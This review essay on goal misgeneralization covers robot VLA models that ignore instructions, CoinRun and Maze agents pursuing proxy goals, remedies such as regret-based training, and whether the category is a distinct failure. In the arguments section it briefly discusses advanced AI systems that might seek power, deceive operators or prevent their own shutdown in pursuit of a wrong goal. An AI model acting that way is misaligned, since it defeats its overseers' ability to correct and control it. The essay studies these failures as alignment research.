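Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed one thing at a time and watched what the robot did when the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket:

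- When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup.
- When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on empty air where the dressing usually stood.
- When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it fetched the dressing anyway.
- When they moved an object, the arm went towards the old position, even after small shifts.

OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ never succeeded once objects had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and $\pi_{0.5}$ stopped succeeding at about 0.4. In the Goal suite with changed positions, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

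*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, trained with methods that included reinforcement learning as well as imitation. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of them.

| Model | Original tasks | Arm starts in a different pose | Objects moved or added | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
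| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 80.1 |

Several models still performed well when the instructions were reworded, which could mean that they understood language well or that they mostly ignored it. Fei and colleagues tested this by deleting the instruction. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined, the robot still tended to go for the original object. Moving the target object also reduced success far more than adding distracting objects, so they concluded that the models had a "positional bias" and did not recognize objects by what they were.

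The scene could substitute for the instruction because the two were correlated in training. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something" and tested $\pi_0$ combined with the paper's own steering method. The robot still succeeded 96.2% of the time in the Object suite, but only 5.4% of the time in the Goal suite. This is probably because the arrangement of objects identifies the task in the Object suite, whereas the Goal tasks share a scene and can be told apart only by their instructions.

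### A remembered movement or a wrong target

These robots plainly reached for wrong objects and places, but the evidence that they did so competently differs from case to case.

The failure under changed instructions comes closest to goal misgeneralization. Every object, including the requested one, was in its usual place, but the robot skilfully went for a different one. Its behaviour fits the aim "do what this scene usually calls for", which always matched the instruction in training. Fei and colleagues describe this from example runs and do not count how often the robot completed the old task, so it is unclear how many failures were of this kind. Shah and colleagues would also want evidence that the robot could do the new task.

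The robot's fetching soup instead of dressing is weaker evidence, because no action could have satisfied the instruction. Stopping would have been better, but nothing in the robot's training taught it when to stop. Its response to the nonsense instruction is weaker evidence for the same reason.

A gripper that closes on an empty spot resembles the mouse that ran to the corner where the cheese used to be. But the mouse found its way through mazes it had never seen, while the robot may only have been repeating a stored movement, which would be a capability failure. Starting the arm in a different pose should help distinguish the two explanations, since an arm aiming for a remembered place could still get there, while an arm repeating a movement would end up somewhere else. When the starting pose changed, success fell steeply for all ten models, to about 50% for the best. This favours the repeated-movement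 explanation, although success rates alone don't show where the arms went.

Both groups described their results in terms of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues wrote of memorization, shortcuts and "hallucinations" of objects and locations, and Fei and colleagues of models that ignore language. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* looks for the cause in how researchers assemble training data. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones that differ greatly from each other but have little variety within them. If one laboratory records only drawer-opening in a bright kitchen and another records only cup-lifting in a dim office, the brightness of the picture predicts the task as well as the instruction does. Domain randomization would prevent this by varying the brightness independently of the task, but a collection of existing recordings already contains these accidental correlations.

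More recent scores are higher, but not all of them measure this problem. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, about two points above $\pi_{0.5}$, and 91.2% on the language part, which rewords the instruction without changing the goal, so a robot that ignores the words can still pass. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that its own model still had limited ability to adapt its movements to objects placed outside its training range. Averages can also hide complete failure on the relevant tests. OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO, according to *RageVLA* (2026), but solves none of the tasks with changed positions or goals.

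*RageVLA* attributes these failures to models learning to replay trajectories. Its remedy is to rearrange the recorded demonstrations by general rules, so that positions vary, and to give the policy the objects' positions directly. The first step resembles the randomization in the 2017 studies, and the second the target inputs that Peng and colleagues used. To check that the policy used the positions it was given, the researchers changed them without changing the original scene, and the policy's behaviour changed. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a different shortcut as the cause, in which cues in the instruction override what the robot sees. Correcting that would also require the words and the positions to vary independently in training.

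## What happens when the goal's position varies in training

If goal misgeneralization is an ordinary generalization gap, the methods researchers already used on such gaps should close it. By 2021 these included larger networks, regularization, more training levels and, in robotics, random variation of the simulator. The agents in the original moved-coin experiment trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues then varied the goal's position during training in CoinRun and Maze.

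### A coin that sometimes moves

In their 2021 preprint, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. They then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted capability failures separately from wrong-goal failures. The separate counts make the result easier to interpret, because an agent that had only become worse at the game would also reach the end less often and so have fewer wrong-goal failures.

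The wrong-goal count fell as the share of moved coins rose, and it was already much lower at 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

This is surprising, because 2% gives an agent very little reason to change. Suppose that an agent that ignores coins still bumps into 55% of the moved ones, about the rate of the program that could not see the screen in the 2023 paper *CoinRun*. It then loses 10 points in the other 45% of moved-coin levels, which lowers its average return by

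$$0.02 \times 0.45 \times 10 = 0.09$$

PPO learns from individual attempts as well as from the average, so it can still correct an agent that averages 9.9 points instead of 10, even though such an agent would normally pass as fully trained. When the agent runs past a coin and gets nothing, the critic's prediction is far too high, and training makes the moves that led there less likely. This probably explains why so few levels were enough, though the experiment did not test it.

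Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short way in all the levels instead of a long way in a few. They trained their agent with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and it learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. A coin a third of the way along is far outside the training range, so reaching it counts as extrapolation under the survey's geometric definition, and standard methods usually extrapolate badly. The agent presumably succeeded because heading for the coin works wherever the coin is.

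### A wider region for the cheese

In Maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear during training. At size 1 the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and larger regions let it appear farther from that corner. A little variation changed the mouse's behavior much less than it changed the agent's in CoinRun. The mouse still tended to go to the corner unless the training region was large.

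One possible reason is that when the cheese is near the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner will often meet the cheese on the way or find it soon after arriving. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent can jump over a coin just short of the end and lose the whole reward.

### The number of levels and the kind of variation

Researchers often recommend "diverse" training, which can refer to the number of levels or to which features differ between them, and by how much. The generator that Cobbe and colleagues built never moves the coin, so adding levels from it increases their number without changing which features differ. If the coin is away from the end of the level in a share $\alpha$ of $n$ training levels, the agent has $\alpha n$ levels from which it can learn to tell the two apart, or about 2,000 when $n$ is 100,000 and $\alpha$ is 2%.

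The count alone doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent can meet thousands of such levels and still learn the proxy if they are a small enough share of its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this in three small games, each set in a grid of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls. They were modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner.
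- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the proxy is to collect keys. The rare levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Distinguishing levels, where an agent that pursues the proxy gets less reward, made up between 0.001% and 10% of training levels. When this share stayed fixed, agents in Cheese on a Dish learned the right goal once it reached about 1%. Agents in the other two games needed about 10%.

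The training settings imply that an agent in Cheese in the Corner trained on about 1.5 million levels in 200 million steps. When 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, the agent saw roughly 15,000 such levels and still tended to go to the corner. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal. The agents did well on ordinary levels. On the distinguishing levels where they missed the cheese, they scored highly on the proxy, so they could still reach the corner or the dish.

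### Choosing levels by regret

The designers of these games knew which levels were informative and could have raised their share by hand. Regret offers a way to raise it without that knowledge. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the shortfall from the best achievable return there:

$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. Take a mouse that always goes to the corner, in three invented levels with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999. The cheese is 20 steps away, except in the last level, where the mouse cannot get to it.

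| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training that prioritizes levels with high regret will focus on the second level, which can correct the mouse, without the designer having to specify that corners matter. Choosing levels by low return would not work as well, because it treats the second and third levels alike. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried choosing levels this way, the agents did not become capable in any levels.

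The method comes from generalization research. Dennis and colleagues proposed it in 2020, before the first moved-coin preprint, as a way to train agents faster and make their skills more robust. They train the agent to minimize its worst-case regret against an adversary, a second algorithm that searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest.

In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization. Suppose that the agent can see the whole level. Then some policy plays every level as well as possible, and its regret is zero everywhere, so zero is also the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training that comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum gives a policy whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels the adversary could choose. The levels in deployment are one such mixture, so

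$$G(\pi, \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \le \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi, \Lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels and $G(\pi, \Lambda)$ is the average regret over it. The policy therefore earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment. Ordinary training carries no such guarantee when distinguishing levels are rare. If the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no single policy could avoid.

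The proof assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels among all possible ones. Real adversaries have to search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two:

- Robust prioritized level replay keeps a list of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them, without any learning. In others the agent trains on levels from the list. The levels with the highest regret stay on it.
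- ACCEL does the same but also makes copies of the levels the agent has just trained on, with 12 small random edits each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese into or out of the corner.

Both need an estimate of the best achievable return. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact value with an algorithm that solves each maze, which is possible only in simple games.

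In Cheese in the Corner, every version of the method taught agents the right goal when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%, where training with a fixed share had failed. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, by the same rough calculation as before, the adversary in Cheese in the Corner would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels during training, but it could copy and edit them to make many more.

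The results were weaker with the practical estimate of regret. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than training with a fixed share. An agent used to scarce keys rarely plays levels with many keys well, even by luck, so its best past return there is low and its estimated regret looks small. The adversary then picks the wrong levels, and ACCEL's editing makes the mistake worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues identify better regret estimates as a particular challenge for future work.

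They also placed the cheese in each of 122 squares of one maze and tested a single trained agent from each set-up. The better methods succeeded for more squares, but some agents still had blind spots, positions where they failed. The method also takes about twice as much computing time, 80 minutes against 40 for each run of the cheese games.

### Learning or borrowing a better reward

Regret-based training draws its information from the reward in rare levels, while two other remedies add information from outside the original training. The 2023 paper *CoinRun*, from the company Aligned AI, tested an algorithm that looks for several reward functions that fit the same training data. After training on ordinary levels, the agent spent 50 steps in each of 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It moved mainly right and saved the images without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these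 images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

A person then looked at one typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels where the coin had been moved, using the chosen candidate as its reward. It then took the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 65.42% for a version that pursued the average of the two candidates without a human choice.

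The gain is impressive given that the human choice is a single bit of information. But the agent also trained on the kind of level it was tested on, so this was not a zero-shot test as Procgen researchers use the term. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary and its owner ran the test, so other researchers would find the result hard to check.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained an agent in Maze with the cheese in a region of the upper right corner and paused training two-thirds of the way through 75 million steps. They then showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's behaviour and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the response included the point that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

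They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, without training it there, and asked the model to pick the better attempt from each of 1,800 pairs. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order, because the model tended to prefer whichever attempt came second. They trained a network on the model's answers to predict reward, and the agent finished its training in the original mazes with this learned reward instead of the game's own.

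The new agent generalized better than an agent trained on the game's reward throughout at region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, most of all at size 4. It did about as well at the other sizes. The comparison included only two agents at each size, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

At size 1 the remedy did not help. The learned reward penalized the mouse for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the mouse finished training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so the penalty could not correct it. All the agents trained this way reached the maximum training return of 10, whether or not they generalized well.

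The language model solved only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a given route reached the cheese 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a hopeful sign for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do.

As a related remedy, Starace (2023) tried to shift an agent's inductive bias towards the intended goal by describing the task in ordinary language. In robotics, the RageVLA project (2026) has also returned to varying the positions of objects.

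### What each remedy needs beforehand

| Remedy | What the designer must know or have |
|---|---|
| More levels from the same generator | Nothing further, but it cannot separate the coin from the end |
| Moving the coin or cheese in some levels | Which feature always accompanies the reward, and a generator that can separate the two |
| Choosing levels by regret | A source of levels that sometimes separates them, a correct reward in those levels, and a good estimate of the best achievable return |
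| Several candidate rewards | Pictures from the changed levels, and a person who can recognize the right candidate |
| Feedback from a language model | A way to generate changed mazes, a model that can judge attempts in them, and training mazes where the corner and the cheese sometimes differ |

Regret-based training comes closest to working without anyone suspecting the proxy, but it is limited to the levels available to it. When exactly zero levels distinguished the goal from the proxy, as in the original game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. Someone therefore had to make the cheese's position editable, just as someone must choose which parameters to vary in domain randomization.

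The language model suggested the proxy by itself, but in one answer it also listed changes in maze size, irregular shapes, moving walls and false cheeses, among other possible causes of failure. Nait El Barj and Sautory acted only on the position of the cheese, which they already knew was the problem.

Random variation and regret-based training both predate the moved-coin experiments and both reduce goal misgeneralization, which partly supports the view that it is an ordinary generalization gap. But a researcher can fix ordinary overfitting without knowing what the agent has memorized, because held-back levels from the same generator reveal the gap and training on more levels from that generator closes it. Neither step works for the coin, because the generator always puts it at the end of the level.

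For cases where no level available before deployment separates the proxy from the goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a different kind of safeguard, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. With some of the methods that Trinh and colleagues tried in CoinRun, however, the agent asked too late.

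## Whether goal misgeneralization is a separate kind of failure

Varying the coin's position during training is an ordinary remedy for a generalization gap, but it works only if someone thinks to do it. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization differs from other generalization gaps in more than the need for this foresight. They call it "a natural category" with its own causes and dangers, and compare it to adversarial robustness failures, in which small deliberate changes to an input fool a network. A sceptic can reply that a policy only maps images to actions, and that the goal exists only in the observer's mind.

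The original project had no formal answer to whether goal misgeneralization is a separate kind of failure. In their 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco used "objective" in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They wanted a stricter definition but left it outside the project's scope. David Krueger, who joined after the first preprint, proposed using a definition from a 2018 paper, and Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote that paper, later ran the test for the team.

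### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, using a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, using a goal and the assumption that the system mostly picks actions that serve it. Every system fits both descriptions to some degree, so the observer chooses the one that explains the behaviour better without becoming too complicated.

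They illustrate this with three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. For a thermostat, neither kind of description is clearly better, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only reacts to the board, but its rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is short, so the goal is the better description.

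To put numbers on the comparison, the observer takes a recorded sequence of moves, the trajectory $\tau$, and works out how probable each kind of description makes it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta(R)\, p(\tau \mid R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

Here $R$ runs over possible goals and $d$ over possible rules. The weights $\eta$, called the prior, express how plausible each goal or rule was before the observer saw anything. If the observer starts with even odds between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives

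$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Suppose a mouse makes 20 moves through a winding maze to an empty corner. Its goal could be any of 400 squares, all equally likely beforehand, and a mouse aiming for the corner would make the best move nine times in ten. Counting only that goal, the agent description gives the route a probability of $0.9^{20}/400$, or about 0.0003. A device in these experiments reacts only to the square straight ahead and to its own last move. The winding route needs different moves in situations that look the same to such a device, so suppose the best rule predicts each move with probability one half. The device description then gives the route a probability of $0.5^{20}$, or about 0.000001. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore about 0.997.

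Orseau and colleagues applied the calculation to a triangle that the experimenter steered around a small grid with walls and four balloons, the only possible goals. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower figure means a better explanation. A difference of 7 means that the trajectory is about a thousand times as likely under the description with the lower figure.

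| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

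The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the path of the triangle in the second row far better than a desire to avoid walls does. Once a viewer knows that rule, the path no longer seems purposeful. The clumsy trip to the balloon still counts as purposeful because that balloon was hard to reach.

### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison in their formal definition. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its trajectories there. They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of trajectory.

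| Trajectory | Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, though the goal is now elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps from an unfamiliar start, unless they cross the memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
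| Robust policy | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison groups the misgeneralizing policy with the successful ones, as the definition requires, and its low reward then distinguishes it from them. The same method would distinguish the hypothetical agents A and B, which have identical average returns, if the observer could do the calculation for CoinRun.

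A script, rather than a trained network, generated all four kinds of trajectory, and Langosco and colleagues designed the second kind to match what they had seen their maze agents do. The table therefore shows that the arithmetic gives sensible answers on clear-cut cases, but it adds no evidence about the trained agents.

The capability failure was also easy to spot. A policy that picks among four moves at random for 50 steps produces any particular sequence with probability $4^{-50}$, which has a negative logarithm of 69.3. The device description scored 69, no better than guessing, and the agent description did slightly worse. The figure of 0.0674 reflects this small difference between two poor explanations, much as the random walk's 0.08 probability of being an agent did in the 2018 experiments.

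Real capability failures can look more orderly than random movement, as with the robot arms that seemed to replay stored movements. A policy that replays a memorized route from the wrong starting point through open space still ends at some square, and every accessible square was on the list of possible goals. The calculation could therefore favour the agent description for a policy that had only memorized its moves.

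### What the observer has to supply

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They add that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the scheme.

The calculation can detect only goals that are on the list. If the four balloons were the only goals listed, a triangle that went purposefully to an empty corner would match none of them. Langosco and colleagues listed every accessible square, which therefore included the old goal square. A list for CoinRun would need the coin, the end wall, moving right and anything else the agent might have learned to pursue. Researchers therefore have to think of the proxy, or at least the family it belongs to, beforehand, just as they do when choosing what to vary in training.

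The weights can also reverse the result. In one of the 2018 trajectories, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed a single goal for the whole trip, the device description scored 64 and the agent description 92, where lower is better. When they allowed an occasional change of goal, the agent description's score fell to 30 for the same moves. The gridworld test did not allow changes of goal, so under its settings an agent that first collects all the keys and then opens all the chests could be classified as a device. One commenter read the Keys and Chests result as this kind of behavior.

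The choice of devices matters too. If an observer allowed every possible computer program as a device, one of those programs would contain a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description by at most a fixed amount, the length of the program that interprets agents. To keep the two descriptions distinct, the observer has to favour devices that are simple or quick to run.

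The calculation takes a lot of compute because the observer has to know, for every candidate goal, how a competent agent with that goal would behave. A computer can work this out for each square of a small grid. For larger environments, Langosco and colleagues mention training a new agent on each candidate reward, but say that this is intractable in practice. At about 30 hours per run, 100 candidate goals would take 3,000 hours.

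They calculated these probabilities only for the gridworld, and it is not obvious what they would be for CoinRun. The best-supported aim of the CoinRun agent is to move right, but this could also be written as the rule "press right, and jump when something is in the way". In that respect the agent is similar to the thermostat. The mouse that ran to the corner is a stronger case. The short rule of following one wall would also get it there, but only after it had gone into the dead ends along the way.

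Other definitions of agency would need different evidence. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a causal definition from Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if it were aware that its decisions influenced the world differently. Recorded trajectories alone are not enough to tell whether a system meets this definition, because the observer has to know what the system would do under changed conditions.

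### Arguments for the category

The main argument for treating goal misgeneralization as a separate kind of failure is that it can do more harm. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its skill can only cause accidents. They are thinking of advanced systems, which might seek power, deceive their operators or prevent their own shutdown in pursuit of the wrong goal.

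The game experiments give limited support to the claim that a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent did worse than an idle agent would have, but no CoinRun agent could, because the game has no penalties. Incompetence can also be deadly, as with the imitation-trained car that brakes only when its own brake light is on. A wrong goal is more dangerous when some outcomes are much worse than doing nothing and reaching them takes skill.

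Another argument is that the usual remedies might make the failure worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make this argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, using agents that plan, such as PlaNet. At each step, PlaNet predicts where many sequences of actions would lead and refines its plan towards those with more estimated reward. If such an agent's model of reward is wrong, they argue, better predictions could lead it to the wrong goal more reliably. They conclude that measures which normally improve generalization "may be ineffective or harmful" when the goal is wrong.

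This is a thought experiment, and the CoinRun agent has no separate models of movement and reward to improve. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and define goals more broadly for such networks. Under their definition, a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They consider it an open question how far existing networks without explicit planning do this.

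Regularization may be a more direct example. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues explain its appeal with a version of Occam's razor in which the simplest model will generalize best. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, partly because they may rely on simpler features. If agents in CoinRun learned "move right" because it is simple, as jbkjr and Langosco guessed, a technique that pushes networks towards simple solutions could help an agent cross unfamiliar levels and also make it less likely to learn about the coin. Neither the survey nor the moved-coin papers report an experiment on this.

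There is also some evidence that the two failures can move in opposite directions. jbkjr and Langosco mixed moved-coin levels into training, and adamShimi noticed in the comments that making 2% of the levels this kind cut wrong-goal failures to about a third but made capability failures more frequent. adamShimi suggested that the agent had learned that it should do something more complicated than run right but could not yet do it. A simpler possibility is that detours for coins expose the agent to more hazards. Either way, a single generalization gap would have combined these opposite changes.

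### Arguments against it

The sceptic's strongest point is that nothing in the network is labelled as a goal. The policy is a single function that produces both the jumps over pits and the run past the coin. Orseau and colleagues would agree with much of this. They describe their result as a "subjective probability" that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge, and hold that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device.

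A description that depends on the observer can still be wrong. The network that Hilton and colleagues published in 2020 seemed to value coins, but a reader who predicted that it would go to a moved coin would have been mistaken. The description "it goes to the end of the level" predicted its behaviour in levels that nobody had yet tried. A sceptic can answer that this description also failed when Langosco and colleagues let their own agent walk through the end wall and it kept going right. The experiments show that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but they leave open what further tests would show it to be pursuing.

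The other objection is that researchers already knew the cause. Langosco and colleagues cite 2020 work by Geirhos and colleagues on shortcut features. They also cite D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification, where many patterns explain the training data equally well and training alone does not determine which one the network learns. They write that their CoinRun and Maze environments have this kind of ambiguity, which makes goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" if the training method's inductive biases do not match what the designer wants.

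They find a third precedent in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that the same behaviour can be optimal under two reward functions that call for different behaviour in other situations, so observing behaviour only in the original situations cannot distinguish them. In goal misgeneralization, the agent is in a similar position with respect to its own reward.

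These concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim that the category has distinct causes. Langosco and colleagues have a better defence based on consequences. A model that fails in a new environment may act incapably or may capably pursue the wrong thing, and earlier work on shortcuts did not usually distinguish the two. The distinction is hard to draw in image labelling, where researchers still argue over whether a network fooled by an altered picture has made an error or has used a real but fragile pattern. This defence drops the claim of separate causes but still treats goal misgeneralization as a separate problem. Goal misgeneralization then becomes a category of failure defined by its outcome.

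Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from badly written rewards by asking whether the agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it. This is harder to check outside games. According to Ngo and colleagues, Shah's team conjectured that goal misgeneralization explained why InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, competently answered questions that its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. To confirm this, someone would have to check that the reward model used in training would have given such answers low scores.

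### How the two literatures cite each other

Langosco and colleagues modified the games from the Procgen paper, cited Peng and colleagues' robot arm as an example of sim-to-real work, and referred readers to the survey by Kirk and colleagues. They write that earlier work on out-of-distribution generalization "largely failed to distinguish" wrong goals from lost skills. They credit safety researchers with the distinction, naming Hubinger and colleagues and Mikulik, both in 2019, as perhaps the first to make it explicitly. They also credit Leike and colleagues, who in 2018 used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between what a model was optimized for and what it appears to optimize.

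The sentence is mostly fair as a description of how generalization researchers reported their results, since many of them published little beyond scores. But it rests on a narrow set of citations. The reference list omits Hill and colleagues' work on ambiguous words, Song and colleagues' work on irrelevant features, and de Haan and colleagues' work on causal confusion in imitation learning. It also omits Zhang and colleagues' study of scrambled mazes, which did separate knowing how a maze works from knowing how much reward its objects give.

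Langosco and colleagues suggest that a model might learn the true cause of its reward if it learned predictors that hold across varied training environments. They cite a general method for this by Arjovsky and colleagues, although Sonar and colleagues had already adapted that method to reinforcement learning in 2020, in experiments with coloured keys.

Citations in the other direction are rarer. Kirk and colleagues' survey first appeared six months after the moved-coin preprint. The revised edition cites work from 2022 but does not discuss goal misgeneralization. It does not cite the moved-coin paper, Shah and colleagues' paper, or the 2020 papers on shortcuts and underspecification. Robert Kirk, the survey's lead author, knew of the moved-coin work at some point, because Langosco and colleagues thank him for feedback on a draft.

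The survey covers several earlier studies that came close to identifying goal misgeneralization, but it sorts them by remedy. Sonar and colleagues appear under learning invariances, Kansky and colleagues under inductive biases, and Song and colleagues under regularization. The survey cites Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent as evidence that policies do badly in slightly changed environments. A reader learns what each group tried but little about what the failing agents did.

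Kirk and colleagues come closest to the distinction in their suggestions for future work, where they discuss systems that learn a reward function from human demonstrations and then train a policy on it. They point out that the learned reward and the policy must each generalize to new environments, which corresponds roughly to the split between goals and capabilities. But they apply this split only to systems that learn the reward as a separate step, whereas the CoinRun agent trained on a correct reward and still went to the wrong place.

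They also raise a different safety concern. They argue that a policy that works without further training may be preferable in high-stakes settings, because people will want to verify or audit it and would have to repeat that laborious work after every update. An auditor who tested the CoinRun agent only on ordinary levels would have approved it.

The survey's omission of goal misgeneralization is only weak evidence that Kirk and colleagues rejected the category. They were cataloguing benchmarks and training methods, and the moved-coin paper by Langosco and colleagues introduced no new training method and only modified versions of existing games. The survey also excluded work on several agents learning together, which would probably have ruled out the example of the agent that followed a misleading partner. The two groups largely agree on the underlying difficulty. Kirk and colleagues doubt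 that any general-purpose algorithm can handle every kind of extrapolation, and they ask researchers to build in specific inductive biases and say where these might do harm. Langosco and colleagues likewise attribute the wrong goal mostly to inductive bias.

Some later researchers have worked in both traditions. In a 2025 study, Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization in the contextual formalism and address it with methods for choosing training levels, which the survey covers under environment generation and optimization objectives. Robotics researchers still use the older vocabulary of memorization and shortcuts.
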